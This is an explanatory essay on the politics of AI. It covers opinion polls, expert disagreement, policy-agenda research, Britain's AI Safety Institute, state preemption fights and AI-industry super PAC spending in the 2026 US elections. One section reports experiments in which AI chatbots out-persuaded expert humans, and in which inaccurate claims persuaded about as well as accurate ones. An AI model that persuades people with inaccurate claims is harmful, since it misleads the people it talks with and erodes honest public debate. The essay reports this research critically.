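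Most of these tests gave people only one side of the argument, whereas in politics an opponent usually replies. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. If the summary is accurate, arguments for AI risk shown alone raised people's estimates of the risk by an average of only 1.3%. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

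### Why informed people still disagree

If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement about AI, people who know the subject well should mostly agree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses interviews from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast to find where such people disagree. Several language models broke each guest's argument into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

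On existential risk, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Present facts made up 39% of the premises, so speakers often cited them but less often disagreed about them.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how it will develop. LeCun expects its abilities to grow gradually, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks by hostile systems. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and he argues that keeping them safe forever would be like maintaining the most complex software ever written without a single bug. A new test of today's models is unlikely to settle the disagreement, since each man could fit the result into his own forecast.

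In the debate about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman thinks the transition will make society richer and is no cause for concern, while Dalio wants an emergency plan. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

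The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had brought sceptics and concerned experts together to find the source of their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues report that months of structured discussion produced little convergence, and that the participants also differed mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals. This may help explain why newcomers at Harvard changed their views more than people who knew the subject. Someone with a settled theory of how AI will develop has probably heard the argument before and has an answer to it.

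The podcast analysis also has weaknesses. Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and in three quarters of cases the models had to add at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. More important, the arguments people give in an interview may not be the reasons they hold a view. For example, a guest who is optimistic because they own shares in an AI company would still defend that optimism with forecasts.

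### Trends and party differences

To measure a trend, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that only a few surveys of the American public had done so, and that these appeared to show growing concern about AI's risks. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey provides a baseline from 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used AIMS data and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Polls from 2026 show current opinion, but they used different questions, so they cannot extend the trends from the earlier surveys.

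In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. Concern was more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (52%), but it varied far more by age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over.

The gap between the parties depends on the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI, by 72% to 61%, which fits the race vision's emphasis on foreign rivals. The parties were only five points apart on a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

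### How questions produce majorities

Most voters (86%) supported that off switch. The question left out who would control the switch, what it would cost and how it would work, so each person could imagine a version they liked. The agree-or-disagree format probably raised support too, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In the same format, 84% agreed with a statement on preventing loss of control, and 82% agreed with one on not building AI smarter than humans until companies can control it.

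The alternative offered can matter even more. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban fell to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the centres came with safeguards. In Annenberg's survey, which offered a neutral option, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% favoured them and 30% were neutral.

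The institute has a stake in these results, because it uses its polls to argue for binding oversight. But wording alone doesn't explain the majority for some kind of oversight, since the institute asked about it in eight ways and support ranged from 59% to 78%, always well ahead of opposition. Still, legislators can't learn from a preference for "standards" over "no regulation" which standards people want, what they would give up for them, or how high a priority they are. In the same poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a prediction about politics, not a statement about their own votes.

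### AI systems as persuaders

Unlike a headline or a talk, which gives everyone the same argument, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, funded the work.

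In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

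| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

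The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

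The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the researchers questioned participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A shift of 1.9 points from one conversation could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people, but that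 would be difficult. The researchers paid participants to keep talking, while a campaign has to get the attention of people who may ignore its messages or hear from its opponents the same day.

The experiments did not measure votes. They paired strangers in text conversations, so they cannot show whether AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a candidate at the door. They also do not support Kulveit's suggestion that chatbots spread ideas of their own, because the researchers told the AI systems what to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned about who gives such instructions. They point out that even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. In disputes over AI policy, those companies would also have their own interests at stake.

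## How lawmakers and officials take up an idea

A campaign can persuade many people without changing the law. Even legislators who share the public's worries about AI need a specific measure to vote for. Governments may ignore an idea for years and then adopt it within months. The best-known account of how this happens is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon.

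### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run partly independently. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies them to American AI policy. In the problem stream, people cite dramatic events, statistics or the results of existing programmes to try to convince officials that the government should do something about a condition. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, and those that last tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with officials' values. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

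A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Suppose a think tank has spent five years refining a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents. Ministers ignore the proposal until an accident dominates the news just as the government needs to look decisive, and the rule then passes within weeks. The argument for the rule hasn't improved, so the date a law passes doesn't reliably show when its supporters became persuasive.

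The think tank in this example is a *policy entrepreneur*, a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted. Policy entrepreneurs often start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to, which officials may welcome. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. These offices have a recognised problem and a willing politician, so anyone with a draft bill has an advantage. Hammond's organisation also trains conservative staff in AI policy.

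Kingdon's model is better at explaining decisions afterwards than at predicting them. If a bill passes, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable political mood, and if it fails, the historian can conclude that one of them was missing. The model is still useful for finding where an idea got stuck. Schiff examined 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. They often mentioned ethics in general statements, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic growth and foreign rivals, as were most of their proposals, such as research funding and a larger technical workforce.

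Privacy and trust fared better than fairness, inequality and human rights. Schiff tentatively suggests that this was because privacy seemed to have technical solutions, and officials could defend trustworthy AI as a way to get more consumers to use it. Inequality had no such convenient remedy, and reducing it conflicted with other aims. In Kingdon's terms, critics of AI's present harms had made progress in the problem stream but had fewer proposals that officials considered workable.

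### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, studied what gets a legislator's attention by acting as policy entrepreneurs. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country. The emails contained information about AI and an invitation to a webinar that December.

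Each office received one of six versions of an email at random, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The frames emphasised either economic and international competition or social and ethical consequences. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

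Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and narratives increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to narratives. Schiff and Schiff concluded that narratives and expert information were equally effective, because the gap was too small to establish a difference. The ethical frame also did as well as the economic one among both Democrats and Republicans.

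Legislatures with more resources responded more, probably because they have staff to read such messages. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI also responded more. The legislatures with the least information may also lack the staff to read emails, which would make them harder for policy entrepreneurs to reach.

The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence about attention, but it is much weaker evidence about policy, because a click takes a second, may come from an assistant, and doesn't commit anyone to a vote. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that narrative messages can even undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

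Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring legislators' decisions. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met with about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each legislator on four chosen at random, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard the briefing on a bill with the positions of those who had not. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) uses such experiments to study how staff briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take. A similar experiment on AI bills would be more informative than another study that counts clicks.

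The emails also represented only some of the rival visions. They drew on the race vision (competition with China) and the present-harms vision (a wrongful arrest), but none warned of extinction. The equal results for the two frames therefore do not show that legislators would respond equally to any well-told story about AI.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Legislators may also notice AI because voters are talking about it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4,895,518 public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. It also included 5,773 *New York Times* articles to represent the media. Schiff used keyword lists to identify which messages discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and one message could count under several of these headings.

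The main difficulty is working out who influenced whom. Schiff used *vector autoregression*, a method for studying several series of numbers that may affect one another. Its central question here is whether past public talk improves a forecast of congressional talk. The forecast has this form, with a weight on each term that the researcher estimates from the data:

Congress's tweets this week = a constant + Congress's tweets in the past two weeks + public tweets in the past two weeks + newspaper articles in the past two weeks + error

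Suppose we expect Congress to post six tweets about AI next week, based on its own recent tweets. If Congress regularly posts eight after a burst of public discussion, then knowing about the discussion improves the forecast, and we can say that the public led. The method forecasts the public's and the newspaper's activity in the same way, so it can also detect influence in the other direction.

Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI in general, accounting for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention, and that Congress did not lead the public. When he analysed the subjects separately, public talk led congressional talk about innovation but not about ethics or competition. A second method, which compared activity within the same week, produced a similar pattern. The table shows how many extra tweets Congress posted when public talk rose by one standard deviation, a common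 measure of how much it varies from week to week. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if there were none.

| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

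Schiff concludes that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. This conclusion is too strong for ethics. The estimated increase of 13% is not small, and Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, which makes any effect hard to detect. The estimates for innovation and ethics are also too uncertain to establish that Congress treated the two differently. The conclusion is more convincing for competition, where the estimate is close to zero.

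A better forecast does not prove influence either, because a new product or scandal could prompt the public to tweet at once and members of Congress to tweet a week later, even if neither group paid attention to the other. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. Schiff suspects that their interest in innovation reflects who discusses AI on social media, and many of them probably work in technology.

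By his figures, the share of Congress's AI tweets that dealt with ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5–6% to 8%. The share of Congress's AI tweets about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Members of Congress must have learned of these subjects from someone other than the people tweeting about AI, perhaps from the researchers, advocates and security experts who were then building their own institutions.

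Research on other subjects also suggests that legislators listen to some people more than others. Schiff cites a 2019 study by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, which found that across 100 topics the general public did not lead Congress, although partisan and attentive groups had some influence. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

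### How Idaho kept AI out of a party fight

Once legislators take up an issue, they have to decide whether it belongs to one party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published in 2026, combine a survey of 129 state legislators with four cases from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, where legislatures passed rules on AI between 2019 and 2022. They identify four partisan triggers, meaning choices that can set off the usual quarrel between Democrats and Republicans:

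- how supporters define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- which groups take part
- which policy subsystem they attach the issue to

A *policy subsystem* is an established area of policy, such as criminal justice or education, with its own experts, lobbies and familiar disputes. A new issue like AI could belong to several. Jacobson and colleagues use the term *subsystem shopping* for placing an issue in whichever area offers the best chance of success.

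In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies first presented the bill as a matter of fairness and transparency. The bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters said such tools could introduce racial bias into decisions, but another legislator denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said cash bail was the real injustice.

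Chaney and his allies then redefined the problem. They argued that nobody could see how the software weighed facts about a defendant, a complaint that did not require agreement about race. They also replaced the requirement to prove the software fair with a milder one, to let the public inspect its records, with no exceptions for trade secrets. The original bill had narrowly passed its committee, but the amended version passed the legislature unanimously.

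The groups involved also made it hard to identify the bill with either party. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. If a computer could also make unexplained decisions about health care, the bill was about the government's use of AI in general. This change of subject was the subsystem shopping, and it meant legislators no longer had to take their usual sides on crime.

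The other important participant was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Its executive director, Jeff Clayton, helped draft and amend the bill. The group's members earn money when courts demand bail, so software that helps judges release people without bail threatens their business. The public argument for the bill was about open government, and the bill probably needed that argument to pass unanimously. But much of the effort came from a well-organised industry with its own reasons for wanting the bill. The case is evidence that wording affects who will support a bill, but weaker evidence that wording alone would have produced one.

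In the other cases, the agreement was fragile. Illinois passed a bipartisan law in 2019 requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Colorado passed its 2021 law on discrimination in insurance along party lines, after ten insurance associations had testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes. In 2022 the state passed limits on facial recognition with some Republican support, after hearing from six academics who favoured the bill. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early consensus was partly illusory, because Democrats could regard a mild rule as a first step while Republicans saw it as a way to avoid stricter ones.

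Their survey supports that suspicion. In it, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation. About half of Democrats (51%) thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. The broadest wording produced the largest majority, as in polls of the public, with 96% supporting the "careful management" of AI.

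Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and those who did probably care more about AI than their colleagues do. The four cases are all laws that passed, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe bills killed by partisan conflict. Their account of how to avoid such conflict still needs to be tested on bills that failed.

### After ChatGPT

The email experiment, the Twitter analysis and the study of partisan triggers all use data from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had little experience of AI as a public controversy, and few of the companies involved had large lobbying operations in the states. Newer studies cover the period after ChatGPT's release but measure different things.

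*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships with the same questions in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

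The survey cannot separate the effect of officials' experience with ChatGPT from the effect of warnings about it, because the second round took place in May and June 2023, after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. Despite their concern, many officials were not ready to act. In the survey, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

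State governments have often responded by setting up committees. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had established one and 18 of these had published reports. It scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in different parts of the economy, and found that benefits received more attention across sectors. The reports called for responsible AI but usually treated risks briefly and one at a time. Many of the same legislatures were considering restrictions, so judging a government's outlook from its bills alone can mislead. But the study compared the reports with academic work on AI risks, and officials may have good reasons to give more space to practical uses.

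State activity on AI also varies with party and wealth. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 state AI bills to find which combinations of conditions went with many or few bills. They found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in wealthy states with Democratic governors. Older, poorer and Republican states did less. Arguments about AI circulate nationally, so this pattern suggests that the same argument has different results depending on whether a legislature has the staff to use it and a majority inclined to regulate. The pattern does not show that wealth or party caused the difference, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

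The political mood in Congress changed faster than the available proposals. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts two Senate hearings held almost exactly two years apart. At the first, in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed new federal agencies, licences and audits, and many were open to bringing American law closer to European rules. By 2025, attention had moved towards AI's benefits and what to do about state laws. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the earlier debate "fear-based". Sam Altman testified at both hearings. In 2023 he recommended an agency to license the most powerful models, and in 2025 he warned against requiring government approval before release. By then a different party controlled the White House and the Senate, but nobody had shown that licensing was unworkable.

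### Britain, from an essay to an institute

Britain created a new public institution less than seven months after a newspaper essay warned about the dangers of AI. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in AI companies. He argued that a few firms were racing, with little democratic oversight, to build systems that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He suggested confining the most dangerous work to a secure facility and banning it elsewhere until researchers could prove such systems safe.

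In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government appointed Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Hogarth recruited researchers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

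Some of the evidence suggests that persuasion succeeded. The government put Hogarth, who had publicly warned of catastrophe, in charge within weeks, and most of the summit's sessions on risk covered subjects his camp cared about. In May, Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT and the open letters had supplied the problem, Hogarth and his colleagues brought a workable proposal for government testing, and a willing prime minister opened the policy window.

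But the government had announced the taskforce in March 2023, a month before Hogarth's essay appeared, so the essay did not create it. The government's statements that spring stressed British competitiveness and the country's own capacity to build and use large models. Hogarth and other advisers more plausibly changed the purpose of an organisation that ministers already wanted. This is an inference from the order of events, and confirming it would require internal papers or interviews with the decision-makers.

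Britain also had reasons to seek a prominent role whatever ministers believed about extinction. It had left the European Union, so it had no vote on the AI Act, but it had strong universities and Google DeepMind in London. Hosting the first world summit on AI safety gave it influence that its market alone could not. Sunak said in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He had personal reasons too. He had long been interested in technology, and his party was far behind in the polls with an election due by January 2025. After the summit, he interviewed Elon Musk on stage.

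These motives better explain why Sunak wanted a summit than why he chose safety as its subject. A prime minister seeking prestige could have held one on AI in medicine or economic growth. The warnings probably helped persuade him to focus on safety, and people who had thought about the danger for years could tell him what an institute should test. National and personal interests help explain which remedies he accepted. Testing models brought expertise and attention to Britain while placing little burden on companies, whereas Hogarth's secure facility would have required the state to stop private research. Sunak's government had already decided in March to leave AI to existing regulators, and in October he said Britain would not rush to regulate.

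Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government kept Britain's AI Safety Institute but avoided introducing those rules. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, it referred to suitable laws without naming a bill. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Days later, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. The American government later dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

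The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. The institute still tests advanced models, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. Hogarth's warning helped to produce an organisation that can find dangerous abilities in a model but, nearly three years after Bletchley, has no legal power to stop a company from releasing it.

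## How campaign money and voters turn visions into political sides

Congress, like the British Parliament, has passed no general law on advanced AI, but American state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument over what AI will become thus turned into an argument over who may regulate it, since people who wanted less regulation had to stop the states, while those who wanted more had to defend them. In the 2026 elections, two political networks that got much of their money from the AI industry spent well over $100 million on opposite sides.

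### From a moratorium to a minimum

This dispute is over *preemption*, the legal term for a federal rule overriding state laws on the same matter. Supporters of acceleration and of the race with China tend to favour it, since fifty sets of rules could slow American companies. Critics of present harms and people who fear catastrophe have separate reasons to resist it, because each group had won a different kind of state law. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, while New York's RAISE Act covers the developers of the most advanced models.

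In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because nearly all senators voted the same way, the vote does not show which of them reject preemption altogether and which only disliked this version. President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order clarified where the country's political factions stood on AI.

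The order did not cancel any state law, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says no president has the authority to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado nevertheless rewrote its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

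A Utah bill on advanced AI models cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in his party's June primary with 69.5% of the vote. The order may have sharpened the division over AI, but there were still Republicans on both sides.

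Members of Congress meanwhile looked for a deal in which the industry would accept federal rules in exchange for Congress overriding state laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to assess the risk of catastrophe, accept independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, though they could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

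On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. Suppose federal law gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident and Utah required a report within 15, as Fiefia's bill would have done. Utah could not impose its shorter deadline under the July text but could under a floor, which would instead override a longer state deadline, such as 60 days. It will be harder to decide whether a state's law is "more protective" overall when it is stricter about audits but more lenient about reporting. Trahan has not released the full text. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

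The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is weak evidence because it rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument on a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said small companies find it hardest to comply with conflicting rules and may leave some states. Butler replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to go further. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

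### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future has the larger fund. It is a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. It started in August 2025 and wants a single, light national standard for AI. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter oversight and has generally defended states' right to regulate. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First.

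| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, with other supporters of AI safety |
| Raised, by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News, and the other figures come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published. Scripps News attributes half of Public First's money to Anthropic, so Anthropic and the president of OpenAI are funding opposite sides, and both have a commercial interest in the rules. The contest leaves out much of the debate described so far, because both networks promote AI and neither campaigns to halt it.

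Both networks work with Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future runs one affiliated super PAC for each party, so it will have allies whichever party governs. Its donors' other gifts are less balanced. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. In their study of state legislatures, Jacobson and colleagues identified the choice of which groups take part as one trigger that can make an issue partisan. Large Republican donations from AI investors made it easier for Democrats to campaign against the industry.

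### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which together with its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that the industry's ads in crucial races avoided the subject of crypto. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes a similar approach by Leading the Future. In Texas, its Republican arm praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York, its Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wanted tougher AI rules, over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of that work and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future.

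The method makes sense if the purpose is to decide who sits in Congress. A voter who dislikes AI may still vote for a candidate who promises lower prices, and an ad about AI would only remind that voter of the disagreement. Legislators still know who paid for the ads. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were scared that the industry would repeat Fairshake's campaign. Money can therefore influence policy without persuading any voter that faster AI development is good, so an election won this way is poor evidence of support for the acceleration vision.

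### The Bores primary

Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and put AI safety at the centre of his campaign for an open House seat in Manhattan. In the Democratic primary of June 2026, he lost to Micah Lasher 39% to 35%, with most votes counted. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him.

Bores had more outside money behind him than Leading the Future spent against him, which weakens the case that the industry bought the result. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending by his allies at more than $19 million, including over $13 million from Public First's network. A later Bloomberg report puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Lasher also received at least $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who had no part in the quarrel between the AI networks. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together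 came to about $18 million, nearly equal to the roughly $19 million spent by Bores's allies.

Bores was also the underdog from the start. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and a 31% chance the day before the vote. Some observers think the attacks helped him by making him nationally known. But Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, so part of Bores's gain may have come from other candidates falling behind. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, he and Lasher were within four points of each other in May polls, and he lost by four. Much of his allies' money arrived late in the race, and nobody can say how he would have done without that money or without the attacks.

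The primary was a poor test of AI regulation because voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies depend on. In his victory speech he said he would not take direction from either AI company with an interest in the race. Leading the Future had defeated a legislator who knew the subject well, but it had not gained an obvious ally.

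Leading the Future may have cared more about warning other politicians. To measure the warning's effect, a researcher could check whether legislators who faced competitive primaries became less willing to sponsor AI bills after June than colleagues in safe seats. The campaign also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

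### Why win rates mislead

According to the Bloomberg report, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress and ten of Public First's 17 won in November, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled at publication. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost one of those two, in Mississippi, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. Leading the Future therefore won 41 or 42 races, or 85–88%, compared with 59% for Public First.

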